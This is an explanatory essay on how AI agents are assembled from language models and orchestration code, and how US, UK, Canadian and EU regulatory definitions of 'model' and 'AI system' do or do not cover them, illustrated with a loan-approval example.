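# Where Regulatory Definitions Draw the Line Between Software and Model, and What Escapes

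## How an AI agent is assembled, and what a legal definition decides

A scope definition is the clause that determines whether a law or a piece of official guidance applies to something. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and automation depend on these clauses more than most laws do, because there is no settled line between AI and ordinary software, and each field has drawn its own. Bank supervisors define a "model", the European Union's AI Act defines an "AI system", employment and data protection statutes define an "automated decision", and medical device law defines a "device". The same program can meet one of these definitions but not another.

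Regulatory definitions that separate software from models are especially hard to apply to AI agents. An agent is a program in which the outputs of a language model, a trained network that produces text from text, choose or trigger actions. Much of the program is ordinary code that people wrote line by line, but the language model's behaviour comes from training data, and nobody can point to the line that produced a given answer. To decide whether a definition covers the agent, a lawyer first needs to know what each part does.

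### The parts, and the order they run in

A language model on its own only returns text, so it needs other software to act. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding code can run, for example to search a database, make a payment or send an email. Orchestration code determines when to call the model, what to send it and what to do with its answer. Engineers also call this code a scaffold, or a harness when they include the standing instructions it sends to the model.

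Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public designs from n8n, a platform on which users wire automations together from ready-made blocks. One of them tracks invoices:

1. Someone uploads an invoice to a chat channel. Code checks whether the file is an image or a document and runs character recognition to turn it into text.
2. Code sends that text to a language model with an instruction to return certain fields, among them the vendor, the total and the amount due.
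3. Code tidies the answer. It strips formatting marks, finds the block of structured data and puts the numbers into a standard form.
4. Code looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records in a database.
5. The comparison yields a "next action", and a switch in the code sends the invoice down the matching branch.
6. In ambiguous cases, code posts a message and waits for a person, who can approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it.

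Step 2 is learned, and the character recognition in step 1 usually is too. Everything else is deterministic code, meaning instructions written by people that give the same output for the same input. The language model never accesses the database, but the figures it returns affect every later step. If it reads a total of 9,100 as 1,900, the tidying step accepts the answer because it is well formed, and the invoice goes through unless the figure conflicts with an existing record. Tang and colleagues note that this design's checks mainly target malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous answers and do not fully test the answer against the original invoice.

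The most common arrangement in their data is a language model with deterministic code on both sides, which accounts for 27% of the places where a language model appears.

Whether a system is deterministic is separate from whether it is learned. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services can answer the same input differently even with that randomness turned off. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest cause is that servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the result. Engineers at Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer matters, and the developers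 of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on their work. A language model run this way always gives the same answer to the same input, even though nobody wrote the rule that produces the answer. A legal definition based on repeatability will therefore classify systems differently from one based on learning.

### Why neither part predicts the whole

A regulator cannot fully predict how an agent will behave from the language model's test scores or from reading the harness code. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five language models inside five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. It then divided the variance in scores among four sources. The model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them (how well a particular harness suits a particular model) for another 12%, and variation between identical runs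 for the remaining 18%. A study of the model or the harness alone cannot reveal the interaction.

In tests of clinical calculation and searching long patient histories, the harnesses also differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good their answers were. On questions that every harness answered, scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 in eight of ten comparisons. Answer rates differed by up to 0.54. Failing to produce an answer also affects someone waiting on a loan or an appointment.

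Some of the large effects reported for coding agents' harnesses may be chance variation between runs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a language model that scored 45.9% on a programming test in one harness and 55.4% in another. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that almost all such figures come from single runs, and that scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on a related test differed by as much as 6 points. They ran seven language models repeatedly in three harnesses. On the hardest 45 tasks, swapping the harness changed the result of about 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same setup.

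The exceptions in their data are large, though. With one language model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, apparently because the model's answers hit a length cap and OpenCode did not let them continue. With a different model, it scored 14 points above one of those same harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that the ranking of language models reverses when the harness changes.

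On this evidence, the surrounding code usually changes average scores only modestly, and the occasional large effect is hard to predict from the code or the model alone. Averages may also be the wrong measure for legal purposes, because a threshold in the code can change which applicants a lender refuses without changing the overall success rate.

### Who sets the path

In the invoice design, people fixed the order of the steps in advance. They could instead have given the language model a goal and a list of tools, and let it choose each next step. The orchestration code would then be a simple loop. It sends the history so far to the language model, runs the tool named in the response, adds the result to the history, and repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit.

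The usual statement of this difference comes from *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Anthropic engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. The post defines a "workflow" as a system that runs language models and tools along "predefined code paths", and an "agent" as one in which the language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the post's clarity and complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone shares their meaning. In everyday usage, "agent" still covers both designs. Where the difference matters, the terms "fixed workflow" and "model-directed agent" distinguish them.

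Many systems fall in between. In a pattern Anthropic calls routing, for example, a language model sorts each incoming request into a category, and code sends it down the matching branch. People wrote every branch, but the model's answer determines which one runs.

Companies have mostly preferred the fixed kind. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, 16 of which ran structured workflows. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the language model makes choices only within each step. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and only inside a sealed test environment. In a parallel survey of deployed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The data lean towards the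 researchers' own professional networks. They were collected from April to November 2025, and the share of model-directed agents may well have grown since.

By contrast, Tang and colleagues found that only 2.8% of the n8n designs had a human approval step between a language model's output and an outside service, such as email or a database. In that step, a person accepts, changes or rejects the output before it takes effect. In 41.8% of the designs, the output could reach an outside service after passing through some logic or checking step, and in 26.5% it could get there directly.

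The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Public templates are often demonstrations, and the researchers counted only explicit approval steps, so they probably missed people who read a saved draft before sending it. Pan and colleagues asked when a person intervenes, which is a broader question than whether a person must approve each action. Still, careful companies' descriptions of their own systems don't justify assuming that a person checks a language model's actions before they take effect.

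### What a scope definition switches on

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides the scope of a law into four questions: what it regulates, whom, where and when. Definitions of AI belong to the first. The law's duties, which may include testing, documentation or notices to the people affected, apply only to products within its scope. Some laws grade their duties, but each grade has its own threshold, and Schuett observes that a court must ultimately give a yes-or-no answer on whether the law applies.

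A few words in a legal definition can determine whether a law covers a product. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft legislation, gives the change from "decisions" to "outputs" as an example. Suppose an agent writes a one-page summary of a loan file for an officer, who then decides. This agent arguably falls outside a law on software that makes "decisions", but without any change to its code, it would be covered by a law on software that generates "outputs".

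The handbook adds that companion terms such as "deployer" or "consequential decision" often do more than the definition of AI to determine who has duties. It also argues that statutory wording now matters more in the United States, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling weakened agencies' authority to interpret the laws they enforce.

A legal definition can cover too much or too little. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulating to achieve the law's aim. New York City ran into this problem after its council created a task force in 2017 to examine "automated decision systems". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a city agency objected that the definition might cover spreadsheet formulas, and by the end of its eighteen months the task force had narrowed its goal to determining which systems needed oversight.

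A definition is under-inclusive if it misses cases that the law should cover. Schuett's example is a definition of AI as a system that achieves its goals. This definition would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goals, even though it is the kind of car a safety law should cover.

A legal definition can easily be too broad or too narrow for an AI agent. Broad wording can cover the code that adds up a column of figures, and narrow wording can miss a language model's judgment because a rule written by a person makes the final decision.

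Four tests for classifying software are in use or under discussion. The first depends on how the software computes its output, and the second on the part that output plays in a decision about a person. The third, used in medical device law, starts from what the maker intends the product to do. The fourth, which appears in some guidance and proposals, would classify software by what happens if it fails.

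### One agent in three settings

A single design can be put through all of these tests. A language model extracts facts from an incoming file and makes one judgment, and code handles the remaining steps. Pan and colleagues found deployed agents in finance, human resources and clinical administration, so these are ordinary settings for an agent.

| Step | Part | Loan | Job application | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
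| Receive the file | Deterministic code | Payslips and bank statements | CV and covering letter | Referral letter |
| Extract facts | Language model | Income, monthly repayments | Qualifications, years of experience | Symptoms, current medicines |
| Make a judgment | Language model | Is the overtime pay stable? | How well does the experience fit, from 1 to 5? | How urgent is the case, from 1 to 5? |
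| Apply fixed rules | Deterministic code | Repayments at most 40% of countable income | Required licence present, fit at least 3 | No symptom on the emergency list |
| Call a tool | Deterministic code | Query the credit bureau | Search earlier applications | Search the appointment calendar |
| Act or ask | Deterministic code or a person | Approve, refuse, or pass to a loan officer | Invite, reject, or pass to a recruiter | Book a slot, or pass to a nurse |

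All three settings use the same general-purpose language model, which the firm rents from an outside supplier and has not retrained. The orchestration code is also nearly the same; only the instructions, rules and tools change. In the basic version, code fixes the sequence of steps, and a person sees a file only if the code cannot process it, for instance because a field is missing, or, at the clinic, if it lists an emergency symptom. The firm can instead let the language model choose the steps, or it can require human approval of every result, and both variations matter later.

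A loan applicant earns 3,000 a month, including 600 in overtime, and would owe 1,000 a month in repayments. The lender limits repayments to 40% of countable income and counts overtime only if it is stable. If the language model returns "stable", repayments come to 33% of countable income and the code approves the loan. If it returns "unstable", countable income drops to 2,400, repayments come to just under 42%, and the code refuses the loan. A person wrote both rules and the arithmetic is the same every time, but the outcome here depends on how the language model classifies the overtime.

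## Banking: a model is a calculation resting on theory

If the lender in this example is a bank, its supervisors will want to know whether the program contains a "model". In banking, the word has a meaning that predates language models. It is, roughly, a method that turns data into a numerical estimate on which the bank relies. A typical example is a credit scorecard, a formula that analysts fit to the records of past borrowers and use to estimate how likely a new applicant is to default.

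Bad estimates can cost a bank a lot of money, so supervisors expect it to practise model risk management. The bank keeps an inventory of these methods, documents how each one works, and has independent experts validate it by checking that its design is sound and its estimates match what later happens.

For fifteen years the US standard was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and issued the same text as Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, carries the same definition.

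### The two definitions, phrase by phrase

| Element | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of method | "quantitative method, system, or approach" | "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" |
| What it applies | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "statistical, economic, or financial theories" |
| What it produces | "quantitative estimates" | "quantitative estimates" |
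| Qualitative inputs | Allowed, if the output is quantitative | Not mentioned |
| Simple arithmetic | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Deterministic rule-based software | Not mentioned | Excluded, unless one of the listed kinds of theory underpins it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
| Methods outside the definition | Need a "rigorous control process" | Left to the bank's own risk management and governance |

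The word "complex" is new. It includes methods with many variables or layers of assumptions, such as a forecast of mortgage losses in a recession, and excludes short calculations. The definition gives no measure of complexity, so banks have to decide for themselves what is complex. A scorecard with two variables applies statistical theory and produces a probability, but a bank could argue that it is too simple to be a model.

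The theory requirement is narrower than it was. A scorecard meets it because statistical theory explains why past borrowers' records carry information about new ones. A loan repayment schedule probably doesn't, because it is only mathematics, and the agencies dropped "mathematical" from the list. They also dropped "techniques, and assumptions", so a strict reading would exclude much of machine learning, where engineers often choose a technique because it predicts well and not because a theory supports it. The agencies evidently don't read the requirement so strictly, since they confirm in a footnote that their principles apply to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". A neural network that scores credit applications therefore still counts. A language model is also a neural network that engineers train by statistical methods, so the word "theories" can't easily explain why it is excluded.

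The phrase "quantitative estimates" narrows the definition more. An estimate is a number that can turn out to be wrong, such as a 4% chance of default. Repayments divided by income is not an estimate when both inputs are known, and a written summary of a loan file is not a number. In 2011 the agencies added that the inputs could be qualitative or based on expert judgment, as long as the output was quantitative. They left that sentence out in 2026, but they still discuss designs that rely heavily on expert judgment, so the omission may not change much.

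The agencies also explicitly exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its "design or use". For US banks, this resolves the objection about spreadsheet formulas that troubled New York City's task force.

Because of the condition about theory, however, the same code can fall inside or outside the definition depending on how its rule was chosen. Suppose one bank's credit committee set the 40% repayment limit because other lenders use 40%. No theory underpins the rule, so the exclusion applies. At another bank, analysts chose 40% based on a statistical study of past defaults. Statistical theory underpins that rule's design, so the bank can't rely on the exclusion, although it could still argue that the rule isn't "complex".

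Money-laundering alerts raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Software that flags suspicious deposits may use limits that compliance staff picked by hand or that analysts fitted to past cases. In a 2021 statement, reported in Banking Exchange's *Regulators reviewing money laundering artificial intelligence rules*, the agencies recognised that not all banks use models in the banking sense for this work and asked how banks were interpreting the guidance. The agencies withdrew that statement and the 2011 guidance in April 2026.

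### Reach and legal force

In 2011 the Federal Reserve asked every bank it supervised to scale its efforts to its size. The agencies now expect the guidance to be "most relevant" to organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller banks can normally rely on their own internal practices, but the guidance may still be relevant to those that use many complex models or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking.

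The guidance also has little force. The agencies write that it contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. A large bank that never validates its scorecard therefore risks supervisory action only if the neglect amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice or leads the bank to break a law.

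The boundary matters less than the argument over it might suggest, because a method that meets the definition comes under principles that no examiner will enforce as such. The definition still affects what banks do, because their validation staff use it to decide what goes in the inventory. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the economic consultancy CRA, describes banks revisiting their model risk management in response to the change.

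The guidance also has a limited aim, since the agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 text also listed poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. If the program misjudges an applicant's overtime and wrongly refuses the loan, the applicant may lose a home, but only the bank's small loss of interest counts as model risk under the current definition. Credit law has to protect the applicant, and it would be unfair to call the banking definition under-inclusive merely for not doing so.

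### The footnote on generative and agentic AI

A footnote to the attachment, separate from the definition, excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance. The only reason the Federal Reserve and the other agencies give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." The footnote does not define generative or agentic AI.

Under the same footnote, a bank's own "risk management and governance practices" should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes from this that generative and agentic systems are still subject to oversight under the expectations that apply to banking organisations in general.

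That reading seems right, but the 2026 standard is looser than the old one. In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that more qualitative approaches, though outside the definition, "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". An examiner could judge whether a bank's controls were rigorous, whereas under the 2026 footnote the bank decides what is appropriate.

### How the loan program falls outside

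In the loan program, a language model judges the overtime and code applies the 40% limit. The program can fall outside the 2026 guidance because of its rules, the form of its output, or its technology, which the agencies excluded by name.

**The rules are deterministic.** They add up income, divide repayments by it and compare the result with 40%, which is simple arithmetic. The code that routes the file to approval, refusal or a loan officer is rule-based software. None of this rests on the kind of theory the definition requires, unless someone derived the 40% limit from a statistical study.

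The language model's answer, "stable", is a word, not a quantitative estimate. Someone could argue that the definition still covers it, because the language model produces the answer by estimating a probability for every word that might come next. The bank could also ask instead for the percentage chance that the overtime will continue. The output would then be a quantitative estimate on any reading, although the language model and its task would hardly have changed.

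**The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI.** The language model is generative AI, so it is excluded however the bank phrases its instruction and whether or not the whole program is also "agentic". The program's status as agentic is less certain, because the basic version is a fixed workflow.

Under the 2011 definition, it was debatable whether the program counted as a model. A supervisor could have treated the whole program as one "system" that applies mathematical techniques and an assumption about overtime to partly qualitative inputs to calculate the share of income that repayments will take. Even if the program had not been classed as a model, the bank would still have had to put it through a rigorous control process.

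The guidance still covers some parts of the lending process. The credit score that the code requests from the bureau usually comes from a conventional statistical formula. That formula is a model in the banking sense, so the agencies' principles on vendor products apply to it. If the bank fed the language model's income figure into its own scorecard, the scorecard's validators would have reason to examine that figure, because the agencies list input quality among the sources of risk, and they might catch the language model's mistakes. But if the bank retires its scorecard and lets the language model judge the applicant directly, the guidance no longer covers the same lending decision.

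### The promised request for information

The agencies may revisit the exclusion. In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such requests ask the public for evidence and often precede new guidance.

The agencies do not appear to have issued the request. On 9 July 2026 CRA still described it as planned. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no request on AI or model risk. The nearest entry is a September request for comment on proposed third-party risk guidance. The Federal Reserve or the FDIC could have acted alone, but the agencies planned a joint request, which the OCC would normally announce to its banks. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing such systems, but according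 to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no expectations for banks.

The agencies have tried to gather evidence before. In March 2021, CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views* announced a request from five federal agencies for information on how financial institutions use AI and what controls suit it. The questions covered machine learning in general, at a time when few banks were using language models.

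### Britain and Canada define the output more broadly

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, May 2023), which took effect on 17 May 2024, defines a model in almost the same words as the American SR 11-7 of 2011. The definition, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, keeps "theories, techniques, and assumptions" but replaces "quantitative estimates" with "output", which the authority says may be quantitative or qualitative. The language model's answer "stable" would therefore qualify as output. The language model must still count as a "quantitative method", but that shouldn't be hard to show, because it consists of numerical operations that engineers fitted to data.

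Under the British text, the Prudential Regulation Authority also asks firms to consider whether to apply model risk management to some deterministic methods, such as decision rules, that are not models in the banking sense but are complex and have a material effect on business decisions. In its rulebook, the Authority explains that advances in technology allow such rules to become "vastly more complex and statistically orientated". The 40% limit on its own is too simple to need such consideration, but orchestration code with several hundred branches might well need it. The American guidance would exclude the same code if it did not rest on theory.

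SS1/23 applies to far fewer firms than its definition of a model might suggest. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) page, it covers banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. A small British lender without that permission could run the same agent and be outside SS1/23.

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), went furthest in broadening the definition. Its *Guideline E-23* defines a model as something that applies theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions or statistical methods, expressly including AI and machine learning, to input data "to generate results". The previous version covered only quantitative estimates, as DWW points out in a note on the change. OSFI released the new guideline on 11 September 2025,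 and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated institutions, including insurers.

Both halves of the loan program could meet this definition. The language model is an AI method that generates a result, and the 40% rule is a judgmental assumption that processes input data. But OSFI also expects a model in the banking sense to have a component that "identifies relationships between inputs", and people could disagree about whether a single division does that.

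Applying the full set of duties to every method under so broad a definition would be unworkable, so OSFI has institutions identify everything that qualifies, rate its risk, and apply full governance only where the risk is more than negligible. The rating depends on autonomy and the effect on customers as well as the sums of money involved. When respondents said the definition was too broad, OSFI replied in the letter published with *Guideline E-23* that it had left it "intentionally broad". Respondents also asked whether low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI granted no exemption and told institutions to set the rating according to how they use the tool.

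### The case for the narrow American definition

The agencies' best argument is that validation effort should be proportionate. Validation takes skilled people and a lot of time. SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year, and it defined "model" loosely enough that a cautious bank could include spreadsheets and simple eligibility rules. Experts who spend a week checking a spreadsheet's arithmetic have less time to examine the forecast of mortgage losses. Ordinary software testing can find arithmetic errors without any theory of credit risk.

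Banks had asked for similar relief. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, urged the federal government to clarify how model risk guidance applies to AI and to take a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" that weighs prudent controls against the benefits of adoption. The exclusion lightened the burden on banks but did not clarify how the guidance applies to AI.

The design of the agencies' guidance also supports a technical argument that they don't make in the footnote. The guidance's validation methods suit estimates. If a scorecard gives a thousand borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank can wait a year and see whether about forty of them defaulted. It can't check a summary of a loan file against a later outcome in this way. The bank also can't inspect the training data of a language model it rents, and the supplier may change the language model with little notice.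 Respondents in Canada raised similar worries with OSFI about vendor products built on proprietary techniques and large, changing datasets.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the agencies' stated reason for excluding AI, arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for any fixed framework to keep pace. On this view, excluding AI from one document did not excuse banks from governing it, because existing risk management expectations and laws on how banks use AI outputs still apply. Premature guidance could also do harm if banks built controls around the weaknesses of one generation of language models and kept them after those weaknesses had gone.

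### The critics' reply

Proportionality is a poor reason to exclude generative AI as a class, though it is a convincing reason to exclude arithmetic. The agencies judge how much a method matters by its exposure (how much business depends on its output) and its purpose. A language model that decides thousands of loan applications rates high on exposure, and one that drafts marketing emails rates low on both. The exclusion treats the two alike, whereas a proportionate rule would separate them, as the Canadian guideline does.

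The technical argument is weaker than it looks when the language model has a narrow job. If the model judges whether a borrower's overtime was stable, the bank can check a year later whether the borrower still earns it. The bank can also run the model on several hundred old files and compare its answers with those of experienced underwriters. The 2026 guidance already allows for methods that nobody can fully explain, since validators may use comparison with other methods where a theoretical review isn't practical. On vendors who withhold their code and data, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies write that "the principles of model risk management remain applicable". If secrecy doesn't prevent a bank from validating a purchased scorecard, some further argument is needed to show that it prevents validating a rented language model. The technical argument keeps much of its force for free-form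 summaries, which are a harder case.

SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, through the spread of machine learning in lending, because it consisted of principles rather than technical specifications. Canada's OSFI faced the same technology and decided that its principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling". Its guideline isn't yet in force, so we don't know whether the approach will work, but it shows that a supervisor could write guidance that covers machine learning.

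Bankers have to sort out many of their concerns about agentic AI themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. There is some evidence that they are not well prepared to do so. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a Wolters Kluwer study which found that most banks were not ready to stop or report an AI model that goes wrong. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it has an interest in such a finding. The exclusion can't be blamed for the figure, because it was less than two months old when the article appeared. But the study suggests that a bank's "own practices" may be a poor substitute for guidance.

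Opinion on the remedy is divided. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) takes a milder view, arguing that the guidance stopped short of rules but examiners already have tools they can use. Examiners have at least begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026).

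How well those tools work depends on whether examiners can act on what they find. For an excluded system, supervisors rely mainly on their power to act against unsafe or unsound practices, and that power is in dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks. If the policies remain, a bank whose loan agent falls outside the guidance may hear nothing from its supervisor until the losses are large.

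## The EU AI Act: an AI system is software that infers

American bank supervisors exclude the loan program from their guidance because it contains a language model, but the language model is the part that brings the program under the EU's AI Act. The Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, mainly governs "AI systems", and under Article 3(1) software is an AI system only if it "infers" how to produce its output.

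### Seven elements, one of which does the sorting

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. The table applies them to the lender's 40% rule, run on its own as a simple calculator.

| Element | Wording of Article 3(1) | Does the calculator meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | Yes, it runs on a computer |
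| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Probably, since it produces its result unaided |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It doesn't need to, because of the word "may" |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes, it enforces a lending limit |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | No, people wrote the rule |
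| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Yes, it approves or refuses |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Yes, the applicant gets the money or doesn't |

Only the fifth element, inference, clearly excludes the calculator. Under the Commission's low bar for autonomy, someone can type in every figure by hand, as long as the program then generates an output that no human has controlled or "explicitly and exactly specified". One could argue that the calculator fails this test because whoever wrote its formula specified its output. But Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, points out that autonomy would then mean much the same as inference. If autonomy means only automation, it can't separate AI from other software.

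The word "infer" is ambiguous. Engineers use "inference" for running a trained model on new input, and statisticians use it for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The European Commission links that capability mainly to the phase in which developers build the system. Software can therefore meet the definition without learning anything after its release, and a language model still infers if engineers have made it deterministic.

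### From a list of techniques to a verb

The Commission's original 2021 proposal defined AI without the word "infers", as software that was built with one or more techniques listed in an annex and that generated outputs such as predictions or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical and optimisation methods.

According to Poretschkin, critics mainly objected that this would cover a lot of conventional software. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to monthly sales, for example, uses a statistical method. Some scholars worried instead that a fixed list would miss later inventions and that legislators couldn't update it fast enough. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the annex in a compromise draft and put machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into two recitals instead. It named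 logistic regression, a common statistical method, as a form of machine learning.

The text adopted in 2024 closely follows the definition, revised in 2023, of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as features that vary between AI systems. EU legislators moved them into the definition itself, which helps explain why they look like requirements but exclude few systems.

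Part of the list of techniques remains in Recital 12, which names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference. The list no longer includes statistical methods or logistic regression, which is now the subject of the main dispute over the definition.

### Rules that people wrote

Recital 12 also excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", regardless of how much harm the rules might do. This exclusion covers the loan calculator and most orchestration code when it runs without a language model.

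In American banking, the calculator loses the exclusion for rule-based software if its 40% limit is based on a statistical study. Under the AI Act, it probably still falls outside the definition of an AI system, because a person chose the number after reading the study. If an algorithm had picked the limit that best separated good borrowers from bad ones, it would be harder to say that people "solely" defined the rule.

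The Act covers some software whose rules were all written by people. In an expert system, developers encode specialists' knowledge as facts and rules, and a general-purpose engine determines which of them to combine. The European Commission cites early medical diagnosis programs as an example of AI based on logic and knowledge.

The best way to reconcile this with the exclusion is to ask whether people also wrote the path from input to conclusion. At the clinic, code that passes a file to a nurse whenever the letter mentions chest pain follows a path that someone wrote. An engine that chains several hundred rules about symptoms may reach a suspected diagnosis that nobody wrote down for that patient. The distinction is weak, since a programmer could reproduce the engine's results with enough nested conditions. The Commission also applies it inconsistently, referring elsewhere in the guidelines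 to "non-AI medical device expert systems".

### The Commission's four exclusions

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025, and the current text dates from 29 July that year. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In paragraph 41, the Commission concedes that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. It then lists four groups of such systems.

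Paragraphs 42 to 45 deal with mathematical optimisation, meaning software that speeds up an established calculation or reduces the computing it needs. In one example, a weather forecast uses a physical simulation, and a machine learning component approximates the slowest parts, such as processes inside clouds. The European Commission reasons that such a component improves computing performance without adjusting a "decision making" model. Its other example, a satellite operator that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth, fits less well because it looks like a prediction followed by a decision.

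Paragraphs 46 and 47 cover basic data processing, which involves no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the software's life. Examples include a database query that finds everyone who bought a product last month and a dashboard that charts sales by region but doesn't recommend which products to promote.

Paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. Its example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position with a formula. The Commission stresses that the program doesn't learn from data, but neither do expert systems, which it treats as AI. Paragraph 39 also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that count as AI. Looking ahead through chess moves is a search method, so the two paragraphs are hard to reconcile.

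The last excluded group, in paragraphs 49 to 51, is simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average or a shop's sales as its usual daily total. The Commission accepts that such programs may technically use machine learning but excludes them "due to" their performance, which a basic statistical rule could match. The law's scope therefore depends on how well the software works, much as in Schuett's example of a self-driving car that drives too badly to count as AI. Read literally, the exclusion would cover an elaborate neural network that predicts loan defaults no better than an average would, even if a lender used it to refuse applicants.

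### Whether logistic regression counts

Logistic regression multiplies each number describing a loan applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. People choose this formula in advance, and a computer finds the weights that best fit the records of past borrowers. Many credit scorecards use logistic regression.

In paragraph 42 the European Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude regression itself from the definition, or only tools for speeding it up. The Commission adds that "those models" can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin finds the explanation confusing, partly because fitting any machine learning model is an optimisation problem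 in which the computer looks for the settings that give the smallest error.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights organisation, takes the narrower reading of the exclusion. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 excludes regression only where it serves optimisation. Paragraph 45 distinguishes improvements to a system's functioning from adjustments to its "decision making models", and a regression that helps decide who receives public benefits belongs with the decision-making models.

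The organisation also argues that the Commission contradicts the Act. Recital 12 states that an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", yet the Commission accepts that regression can infer while denying that it goes beyond basic data processing. The organisation also objects to the Commission's suggestion that many years of established use can indicate basic data processing, because a method's age is no evidence of whether it infers.

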